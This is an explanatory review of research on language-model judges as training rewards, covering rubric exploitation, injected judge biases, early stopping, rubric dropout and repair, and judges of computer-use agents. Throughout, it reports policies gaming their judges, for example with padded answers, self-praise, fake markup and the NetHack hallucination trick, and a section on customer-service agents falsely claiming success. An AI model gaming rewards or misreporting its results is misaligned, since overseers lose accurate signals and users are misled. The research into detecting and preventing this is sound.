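GRPO trains a policy on the differences between the scores of its answers to the same question. Suppose the policy writes eight answers, seven good and one bad. A judge that passes all eight is right 87.5% of the time, but the policy learns nothing from the tied scores. If a judge instead scores every answer three points too low on a ten-point scale, every score is wrong, but the policy learns as much as it would from a perfect judge because the constant error cancels out.

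Ties can also remove part of the signal. If six of the eight rewards are 0.8 and the other two are 0.6 and 0, the six top-scoring answers each get an advantage of +0.47, so the update reinforces them equally even if one is much better than the others. In this group, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and science questions. The judge, either Qwen2.5-3B or the larger GPT-OSS-20B, gave each criterion either a true/false verdict or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers also compared the judges' verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies on two tests per subject, which gives 16 comparisons.

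The 0-to-10 scale produced fewer ties in every setting. It led to the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons, but the two judges behaved very differently:

- With GPT-OSS-20B, the scale made the judge less accurate in all four settings, yet produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons.
- With Qwen2.5-3B, it made the judge more accurate in three of four settings, yet produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons.

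The more accurate scoring format was usually the worse one for training, but the differences are small. With GPT-OSS-20B, the scale gained about 1.1 points out of 100 on average, and several of the individual gains are within the variation between repeated runs. It is also unclear how much these policies learned. In the same paper's search experiments, the untrained 1.5B model scores 36.5 on one of the science tests, more than any of its trained versions in these comparisons, although the set-ups may differ. I would not read much into a one-point gap between formats.

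When Qwen2.5-3B, the weaker judge, gave its verdict before its written critique instead of after, the trained policies scored about 1.8 points higher on average. With GPT-OSS-20B, the average difference was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an error in a weak judge's critique may influence the verdict that follows. Grading all the criteria in one call saves a great deal of work, but it lowered the policies' scores by about 1.2 points with Qwen2.5-3B and 0.4 with GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen2.5-3B graded more leniently in batches, especially on criteria in the first part of the list.

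Trained judges show a similar gap between evaluation and training. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained two reward models on the same preference data. One gave each answer a number, and the other compared two answers in writing and named the better one. The comparing model was clearly more accurate on benchmarks of answer pairs, but most of that advantage disappeared when the models supplied rewards. To get a number from the comparing model, trainers usually take the probability it assigns to its verdict. After the model has written out its reasoning, that probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1, whether one answer is slightly better or much better.

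Wang and colleagues' alternative has the judge compare the sampled answers with one another and rewards each answer by its number of wins. Compared with using the probabilities, this raised the trained policy's score from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, and from 52.9% to 57.3% on MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions. Wang and colleagues argue that the number of wins also reflects how far apart the answers are in quality, but this seems doubtful, because a consistent ranking of eight answers always gives 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, whether the answers are nearly identical or very different. The method removes ties, but when the answers are equally good, it also updates the policy at full strength on a meaningless ranking.

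### A weak judge and a strong one

A policy can earn undeserved reward from a rubric in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something important, such as a penalty for false statements. A better judge can fix the first problem but not the second, because it still scores only the criteria in the rubric.

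Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once for each combination of prompt set (about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts) and judge (GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B). They kept everything else about the training the same. Every 25 steps, a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the model's answers to 300 test prompts, using the same rubrics as the judge. The panel's grades were not used in training.

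The main measure concerns criteria that the training judge credits at one checkpoint and did not credit at the previous one:

exploitation rate = weight of the newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%. A criterion counts as exploited only if every panel member rejects it, so the measure is conservative.

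| Run | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the reward rose steeply throughout training while the panel's score levelled off early. By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the policy's apparent improvement was false credit. With the strong judge, the reward and the panel's score rose together.

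Part of the rise in the weak judge's rate may come from borderline criteria rather than growing exploitation. As a policy runs out of real improvements, more of its new credits come from criteria that pass at one checkpoint and fail at the next, and a weak judge gets more of those wrong. The rate could therefore rise even if the policy's quality stayed the same. But the weak-judge policy also got worse on an outside test of 1,000 HealthBench conversations graded by GPT-4.1. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316, a final improvement over the untrained model nearly twice that of the weak-judge policy.

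Larger policies also exploited the weak judge. When 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 trained with it on the medical prompts, their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The panel gave the larger models higher scores overall, so they met more of the rubric criteria, but false credit made up a similar share of their gains.

In a separate check on answers from older GPT-4 models, Mahmoud and colleagues compared every judge with human experts. They used macro-F1, an accuracy score out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. The weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 and 80.1. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, so this check does not show that the panel was any better than the strong judge. In training, the policy rewarded by the strong judge kept improving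 while the one rewarded by the weak judge got worse, even though the two judges were only four to six points apart, a gap that a developer might reasonably ignore to save money.

Each of the four settings had only one training run, so we cannot tell how much the curves would vary across repeated runs. However, later runs with other policies and a different checking judge provide some independent support for the weak-judge result.

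### What the judges got wrong

The four runs contained 53,447 false credits. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each one using the reasons the judge and panel had written, and sorted the explanations into three groups of roughly equal size. The rubric for the question about why a steel ship floats can illustrate the three groups.

**Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The answer supplies only some of what the criterion requires. For example, one criterion in the ship rubric requires an upward force equal to the weight of the displaced water. An answer that mentions the upward force but not its size should fail, but a judge that overlooks the omission passes it.

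**Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge credits the answer with something it never states. For example, if the answer mentions that the ship is hollow, the judge may credit it with explaining that air lowers the ship's average density.

In **loose matching (29.4%)**, the judge gives credit to an answer that is on the right topic but makes a different claim. For example, a remark that steel is heavy might earn the credit meant for contrasting the ship with a solid steel block.

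In most errors in the first group, the judge passed a criterion that required two things when the answer had only one. The grading prompt had already told the judge to fail a criterion if any part was missing, so clearer instructions alone may not help much, but splitting such criteria into separate ones might.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong judge, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. The policy apparently produced more and more of the answers that judges tend to over-credit anyway, which are long, on topic and slightly short of meeting the criterion, rather than discovering an unusual trick.

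### When the rubric leaves something out

To look for faults in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare the trained and untrained models' answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. In the comparison for the medical model trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

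The scores without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy had declined:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The rubrics probably caused the decline by rewarding added content far more than they penalised errors. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and less than 9% to errors or faults it should avoid. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell slightly. An extra paragraph could therefore earn points and would rarely lose any. The ship rubric has the same weakness, since it penalises the claim that steel is lighter than water but would let an answer make other false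 claims without losing points. Answers grew to 2.8 times their original length in medicine with the strong judge and to 4.1 times with the weak one, and they contained more incorrect claims. This evidence is correlational, and nobody reweighted the rubrics to see whether the decline would stop.

When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the untrained model's prompt, its answers earned 0.75 of the available reward in medicine and 0.65 in science. No trained checkpoint scored that high without the rubric. The model could evidently already produce most of the required content when told what to include, so much of the training may have taught it to guess what a rubric would ask for, for instance by covering every likely topic.

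The comparison without the rubric is also biased, because its prompt favours the untrained model's shorter answers. The prompt listed conciseness as one of five qualities to score and told the judges to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That is sensible advice for medicine, but some of the 78.4% must be due to it. On the other hand, several judges in controlled tests preferred padded answers, while the judges here chose the shorter ones. No physicians compared the two models, so it is unknown how large the decline would look to a doctor.

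A stronger judge still reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in science, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric. These results also make the HealthBench improvement look less secure, because HealthBench uses rubrics too, and about three quarters of their weight rewards content that is present. HealthBench can show that a training judge was too generous, but a policy that has learned to include everything would do well on it.

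### Adding a known bias to the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows an answer's true quality or which of a judge's many preferences the policy has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a preference of their own. They treat any judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + effect of the judge's biases + random error.

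Their system, called CHERRL, builds the reward from two parts that they can track separately:

training reward = score from an ordinary judge + 0.5 × bonus.

The bonus is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. An answer worth 0.6 earns 1.1 if it has the feature, which is more than a perfect answer earns without it. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of medical conversations, for eight settings in total. They date the start of exploitation to the step at which the reward has diverged from the ordinary judge's score and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers.

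| Bonus for | Start, instructions | Start, medicine | IFBench score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No bonus | – | – | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Particular words | step 116 | step 91 | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Blessings | none | step 68 | – | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | step 478 | step 460 | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Fixed layout | step 301 | none | 27.3 | – |

The last two columns give the final scores on outside tests, IFBench for the policies trained on instructions and HealthBench for those trained on medicine. In every setting with exploitation, the policy scored lower than one trained without the bonus, and in four of the six it also scored lower than the untrained model.

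The policy did not exploit the judge's bias toward blessings in general instructions or toward the fixed layout in medicine. Wang and colleagues think these features were too rare in those contexts for the policy to find them in the time available. This fits how GRPO works. If no answer in a group contains a blessing, none receives the bonus, and the judge's bias has no effect on the update. The judge is still biased, though, and the policy might learn to exploit that bias in a longer run or with different prompts.

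Exploitation tended to begin later when the feature was less common among good answers early in training. Over the first 60 steps, the odds that an answer contained self-praise were about half as high among successful answers as among unsuccessful ones, and exploitation began late. Particular words and blessings were about equally common in both groups, and exploitation began early. A feature that often accompanies good answers spreads as the policy improves, and the bonus then drives its further spread. With six settings this is suggestive at most, but it would mean that policies first exploit the biases that are hardest to separate from real quality.

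The judge's bias toward self-praise did the most damage, even though the model being trained took more than 450 steps to start exploiting it. A developer who had tested the judge in a 400-step run would have missed it.

Once a policy found a feature, its use of that feature usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The fixed layout spread more slowly, probably because it was harder for Qwen3-4B to produce. When asked to use the layout, the model succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus had little effect on how fast the layout spread.

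On Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a language model compares chat answers, two of the six exploited policies scored 1.5 and 2.1 points lower than the policies with no bonus, but the other four did about as well or better. One of those four, which had learned to praise itself on the instruction data, scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy with no bonus. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the preferences that the policies had learned to satisfy. If so, a second judge is a poor safeguard unless it lacks those preferences.

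CHERRL isolates judge error because the bonus is unrelated to the rubric. The bonus is much larger and more consistent than most natural biases, so the speed and severity of the damage probably do not carry over to ordinary training. The "ordinary" score comes from another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, which has its own biases. But the controlled starting points allow tests of detection methods. An AI agent that could search the training logs, without seeing the bonus, placed the start within 20 steps of the reference on average. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six cases.

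### Stopping in time

The simplest remedy for a policy that peaks and then declines is to stop at the peak. The training reward cannot show when that is, because it keeps rising, and a panel of leading models is expensive to consult every 25 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that uses only the policy itself:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each test question.
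2. Calculate the average log-probability per word fragment that the policy assigns to those answers with the rubric in the prompt.
3. Calculate it again for the same answers without the rubric.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

The result is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. In all four runs, this measure followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. For the three policy sizes trained with the weak judge, stopping when the measure peaked would have lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13% from its best. The measure is promising and takes little compute, but it tracks progress towards the rubric. If the rubric rewards long answers with errors in them, the measure will keep improving while the answers get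 worse.

### Penalties during training

Another approach changes the update so that the policy is less likely to settle on answers that fool the judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tests this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Because the answers are known, an exact check can measure the harm from training on the judge's scores. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was given the correct answer and scored each attempt from 1 to 5.

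| Policy | Untrained | Exact check as reward | Judge, no penalty | Judge, drift penalty | Judge, gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, training reduced the share of problems the larger policy solved from 37.5% to 1.9%. In runs of this kind, the policy learned to add extra brackets and made-up markup tags, which the judge scored highly. The judge was given the correct answer and only had to compare the policy's answer with it, so the rubric was not at fault.

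The usual safeguard, the drift penalty, keeps the policy close to a reference copy. The gradient penalty discourages solutions where a small change in the policy's weights would change the reward a lot. The reasoning is that false high scores tend to be fragile. A strange arrangement of brackets may get full marks while a slight variation gets none, but a sound solution is still sound when reworded. The gradient penalty recovered most of the lost accuracy, but training on the judge's score still produced a worse policy than training on the exact check.

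Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a mistake that is not fragile. The errors in the medical and science runs may be of this kind, because a judge that passes any answer on roughly the right topic will keep passing it through many changes of wording. The method has worked with a very small judge on mathematics, and it would be useful to test it on rubrics.

### Dropping criteria at random

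In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make rubrics harder to exploit by leaving out a random share of a prompt's criteria at each training step and computing the reward from the rest. They drop the same criteria for all answers to that prompt, so the scores remain comparable. Many rubrics contain generic items such as "well-organized", and a policy that finds a shortcut to satisfying one earns reward for it on every prompt that includes it. With dropout, it earns that reward only some of the time.

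On average, dropout shrinks every answer's lead by the same proportion, and GRPO cancels this shrinkage. The remaining noise is larger for a lead that depends on one criterion. Suppose two answers are each four points ahead of the group, one because of a single criterion with weight 4 and the other because of four criteria with weight 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average two points. But the standard deviation is two points for the first answer and one for the second, so improvements spread over several criteria give the policy a steadier signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have shown that it is the mechanism.

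GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training for Qwen3 policies of three sizes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policies on harder HealthBench questions and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The table shows the average scores Claude gave late in training, between steps 400 and 600, next to the best score the policy without dropout reached at any time.

| Subject and policy | Best score, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
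|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Late in training, dropout raised scores by up to 3.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. It had little effect on a policy's peak score, so it helped by slowing the decline that followed. The 8B science policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and still fell 16.4 with half the criteria dropped.

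In every row of the table, the best score without dropout is higher than any late score with it. A developer who stopped the ordinary run at its peak would therefore have a better policy than one who used dropout and trained to the end. Dropout is more useful to a developer who cannot tell where the peak is, and it can be combined with early stopping. It needs no extra calls to the judge, so trying it costs almost nothing. The best share to drop varied with the subject and the size of the policy. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

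Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement, which weakens random dropout. If two criteria both ask for clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises that to 50%, and it improved the late scores further at every size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's answers lowered the late scores, with 27.0 in medicine compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. The policy may already have been learning to exploit those criteria.

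Claude Sonnet also used rubrics to grade the answers, so the experiment measures judge error but provides little evidence about criteria missing from the rubrics. There are signs that the rubrics still missed some criteria. Late in the science run without dropout, every answer ran to the maximum length, with repeated headings and placeholder lists. The policies trained with dropout wrote more varied answers, but nobody compared them with the untrained model's answers without using a rubric.

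### Repairing the rubric

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for missing criteria in a model-written rubric before training begins. In the paper's example, a rubric that only checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that also puts Paris in Asia. The system revises the criteria to cover such gaps, and keeps a revision only if it lowers the faulty answer's score and leaves the other valid criteria intact.

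On nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model had written in a single attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. On JudgeBench, the repairs raised the average number of criteria only from 4.4 to 4.7, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

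The researchers then trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 ordinary user requests. GPT-4.1 graded the policies on three chat benchmarks, and those trained on repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted to remove the advantage of longer answers.

| Policy | Untrained | Single-attempt rubrics | Best competing method | Repaired rubrics |
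|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

This benchmark compares whole answers without using the training rubrics, so it can detect faults that those rubrics omit. It also adjusts for length, which matters because longer answers were the main sign of incomplete rubrics in medicine and science. These results are therefore better evidence about missing criteria than another rubric score would be.

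The gain over single-attempt rubrics shrinks from 6.2 points for the weakest policy to 0.7 for the strongest, where the lead over the best competing method is only 0.3. Better rubrics may matter less to a policy that already avoids the faults they catch, or a strong policy may make subtler mistakes that the repair process does not cover. These figures compare finished policies, so they cannot show whether a repaired rubric delays the decline that sets in after hundreds of training steps. Yang and colleagues also rely on language models to decide what counts as a serious fault, so the repaired rubric will omit any fault those models miss.

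## Judges of what an agent did

A language model used as an agent takes actions instead of only writing an answer. It clicks through a website, edits a slide or calls a company's booking software. The judge uses a record of each action and what appeared afterwards to decide whether the agent did what the user asked. If the record includes screenshots, the judge is a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text.

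### Why a record is harder to judge than an answer

The first difficulty is that an agent's run can be long. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a judge has to work out which of tens of sub-goals each step serves and whether it makes progress, sometimes for hundreds of steps. One request can contain 500 megabytes of screenshots, and the researchers succeeded only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

The evidence that shows whether an agent succeeded may also be off the screen. A terminal window shows only the last few lines of output, which can look the same whether or not an earlier line reported an error. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a language-model judge with a program that inspects the application's state after the agent finishes. On 120 tasks that people also graded, the program matched the human verdict 113 times, while the judge matched it 95 times.

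Training an agent adds the problem of deciding which steps deserve credit for the result. An agent may take fifty steps and then receive a single reward, and GRPO gives all fifty the same advantage. If every attempt in a group fails, the agent learns nothing about the task from the outcome. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, found that every attempt failed in 9 of 16 groups in the first round of training on simulated household tasks, and in 14 of 16 on a simulated shopping site.

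### Two early designs

In 2023, Kwon and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by using small games that a program could describe in a few lines of text. In one, an agent called Alice bargains with a fixed partner over books, hats and balls. To train a stubborn Alice, the user supplies three sample negotiations, each labelled yes or no for whether Alice was stubborn, with a short reason. GPT-3 then answers the same question about each new negotiation, and its answer becomes the reward.

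The table shows how often GPT-3's labels were right during training and how often the finished agents behaved as intended. The comparison agents learned from a small classifier trained on the same examples or, in the matrix games, from GPT-3 without a description of the objective.

| Game | GPT-3's labels | Agent trained on them | Comparison agent | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
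| Accepting or refusing a split of money | 91% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| Two-player matrix games | 61% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 90% | 80% | 33% | 84% |

In the matrix games, the agents did better than their labels because an agent needed to learn only one acceptable outcome, while a label counted as wrong if it included any unacceptable one. In the negotiation task, agents did worse than their labels when the goal was a versatile Alice who never repeated a proposal. The small classifier was about as accurate as GPT-3 because it answered "no" 96% of the time and most negotiations were not versatile, but an agent that is almost never rewarded has little to learn from. In a pilot with ten users, agents trained on a user's own examples scored 3.7 out of 5 for matching the chosen style. Agents trained on the same examples with the labels reversed scored 1.6, but reversed labels are a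 weak baseline.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, took on NetHack, a dungeon game in which a standard agent trains for a billion steps. Asking a large model about each step would be hopelessly slow, so they moved all the questions to before the game:

1. They collected screens from games that an existing agent had played. Between 10% and 20% of screens carry a short message, such as a report that a door has opened.
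2. Llama 2 70B read pairs of messages and chose the more promising event in each pair, or neither.
3. A small network learned to score messages so that its scores predicted these choices, in the same way as the reward models fitted to preferences between texts.
4. A new agent played the game, and the network scored each message it met.

Llama 2 is needed only in the second step. After that, the small network approximates its preferences and can score messages with very little computation, including messages that Llama 2 was never given. Klissarov and colleagues also set low scores to zero and reduced the reward each time a message recurred within a game, so that an agent could not keep earning reward indefinitely from the same event.

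Agents trained only on this reward reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. Agents trained on both rewards also passed the game's check for finding the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, about 30% of the time. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. But these agents almost never left the first level. They had learned to kill a particular monster, eat its hallucinogenic corpse and wait until another monster looked like the oracle, which was enough to pass the check. Agents trained on the game's reward alone did not find this trick. Neither did agents whose reward came from a reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning, and they went down into the dungeon as intended.

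### Accuracy on websites and phones

Later judges assessed agents that used real software. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on 1,302 records of web agents that experts had labelled. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the records each judge passed were failures. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8%, but they passed only 55.9% of the real successes, because a rule rejects valid solutions that its author did not foresee. A judge described in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) had about the same precision as the rules when it ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, and it also rejected many real successes.

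*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 combinations of judging method and model on 931 records of agents using phones. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The graduate students who labelled the records agreed with each other 88% of the time before discussion, so the best judges were roughly as reliable as one student. A plain prompt with 48 evenly spaced screenshots did about as well as the elaborate methods or better, and it beat a prompt with only the last screenshot by 2.4 to 7.0 points.

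The type of error depended on the model. Wang and colleagues examined records that at least four of five methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of these 48 records were successes that the methods rejected, often because the decisive moment came before the last screen. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures that the methods accepted, for instance when the agent had ignored the requirement to find the *nearest* car park.

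Better use of the screenshots seems to reduce false approvals. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a judge that writes a rubric from the task alone, then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. They report a false-positive rate of 1% to 8%, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier judges. They refined the design over 32 experiments scored against human labels, so it may do somewhat worse on unfamiliar tasks.

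### False reports of success

An agent may tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. Advani (2026) calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, which studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, 1,730 of which failed. The agent claimed success in 45% of the airline failures and 48% of the retail ones, but in only 3% of the telecom failures. This may be because the simulated telecom customer could check the result independently, but telecom was the only setting with such a check. Coding agents that explicitly reported whether they had finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures.

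Advani then asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to tell false successes from real ones. Each judge's score is the chance that it finds a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 50%. The best combination of judge and prompt scored 64%, and giving the judge the full task specification did not help. Judges rated records with confident closing phrases as more complete, whether or not the agent had succeeded. Removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score from 58% to 64%.

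This test leaves out failures that the agent admitted, which are easier to spot, and the models are no longer current. Still, when each method could flag 10% of conversations for human review, a simple word-frequency classifier caught 72% of false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it needed labelled examples from the same line of business to work well. An agent trained on such judges' verdicts would presumably learn to sound confident.

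### SeekJudge

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, started by testing why long records mislead judges. They took 123 records that could each be judged from a single screenshot, and always showed the judge that screenshot. As they added other screenshots from the same record, the judge's precision fell from 56% to 45%, and its F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 68 to 61. Adding noise images of the same size did no harm, so the drop came from competing content, not from length itself.

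Their system therefore separates finding the evidence from reading it. One model with nine billion parameters plays four roles:

1. **Condense** compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes down what changed.
2. **Ground** identifies what the action touched, turning the coordinates of a click into the name of a button.
3. **Seek** reads the resulting text timeline. If the timeline does not settle the matter, it picks one screenshot and poses a question about it.
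4. **Analyze** answers that question from that screenshot alone. Seek can then ask again, for up to eight rounds.

No role reads more than two images at a time. At the end, Seek rates the whole record on seven scales, including one for how much of the goal the agent completed, and assigns each step to one of nine classes. A small statistical model turns the seven ratings into one score. Wan and colleagues trained the nine-billion-parameter model to imitate two larger models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on about 10,900 tasks.

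The table gives F1 scores for SeekJudge, three earlier judges and a general-purpose coding agent, Codex. CUAStepBench is Wan and colleagues' own set of 278 difficult records. The labels in OmniGUIRewardBench come from rules, so rules cannot be tested on it.

| Judge | CUAStepBench | AgentRewardBench | OmniGUIRewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 82.2 | – | – |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 77.9 | – | – |
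| SeekJudge | 74.2 | 76.6 | 85.1 |
| World-State-Model | – | 71.7 | – |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 68.5 | 62.6 | 83.8 |
| OS-Themis with Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.8 | 53.6 | 73.7 |
| Rule-based check | – | 67.1 | – |

The results on CUAStepBench may overstate SeekJudge's performance. To find hard cases, Wan and colleagues kept only the records on which a version of SeekJudge built from the larger models was unsure. This removed any records that version had judged confidently but wrongly. But they did not select the records in AgentRewardBench, and SeekJudge's lead over CUAJudge is larger there. They also fitted the final scoring model to labels from all three benchmarks, but holding out the records being scored changed the results by less than two points.

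The training experiment used GRPO on three groups of tasks from OSWorld, a collection of desktop tasks with programmatic checks. The groups covered the Chrome browser, the Impress slide editor and the operating system. The table shows success on held-out tasks, averaged over the three groups and over five points in training.

| Reward used in training | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
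| Rule-based check | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |

On the test tasks, agents trained with SeekJudge beat those trained with the rules by 3.3 points on average, even though the rules also graded the test. The standard error is 1.15 points, but it covers only variation between repeated runs, and there were just 58 test tasks. On the training tasks, the rule-trained agents did better, succeeding 51% of the time compared with 44% for SeekJudge's. Each group had only 12 to 24 training tasks, so the rule-trained agents may have overfit to them.

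Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement to a finer reward as well as a better judge, since the other two judges gave only pass or fail. The evidence that the finer reward helped is weak. On the slide tasks with UI-TARS, the success rate was 30.4% with the rules, 35.9% with a pass-or-fail version of SeekJudge, 33.6% with a graded version, and 38.8% with the full version, which adds step scores. Repeated runs typically vary by about two points, so the order of the three SeekJudge versions is uncertain.

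Training is delayed when the judge starts only after the attempt is over. With SeekJudge run this way, each round of interaction took 58.5 seconds, of which 18.3 were overhead, mostly waiting for the judge. SeekJudge's Condense and Ground steps need only screenshots that already exist, so they can run while the computer carries out the agent's next actions, and only the questioning has to wait until the end. Overlapping the work this way cut the overhead to 7.9 seconds and the whole round to 48.8.

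### Scoring the outcome and scoring the steps

An agent can work well and still fail, for example when it finds the right product but then reaches a login page and has no password. Rosset and colleagues give such an agent full marks for process but record a failed outcome. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) used a judge to find customer-service agents that reached the correct result but broke procedure, such as by inventing a policy. When such violations counted as failures, GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%, and a Mistral model's fell from 68% to 16%.

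In training, step scores can also direct credit to the steps that helped. Suppose a search agent has to name the river that runs through Mozart's birthplace. It looks up the birthplace and finds Salzburg, then repeats the search in different words and learns nothing new. Finally, it looks up Salzburg's river and correctly answers "the Salzach". Two of the four attempts in its group succeed, so GRPO gives this attempt an advantage of +1.

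Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, redistribute that advantage. A judge gives each search *p* = 1 if it brought new, relevant evidence and the agent reasoned correctly, and *p* = 0 otherwise. Then

advantage of a search = advantage of the attempt × number of searches × e^(α*p*) / (sum of e^(α*p*) over all searches),

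where α sets how strongly the useful searches stand out. With α = 1:

| Step | Outcome only | Redistributed |
|---|---|---|
| Finds Salzburg | +1.00 | +1.27 |
| Repeats the search | +1.00 | +0.47 |
| Finds the river | +1.00 | +1.27 |
| Answers | +1.00 | +1.00 |

Outcome scoring reinforces wasted searches as much as useful ones. Redistribution still reinforces wasted searches, but less. The method does not redistribute reward within failed attempts, because it is often unclear which search caused the failure.

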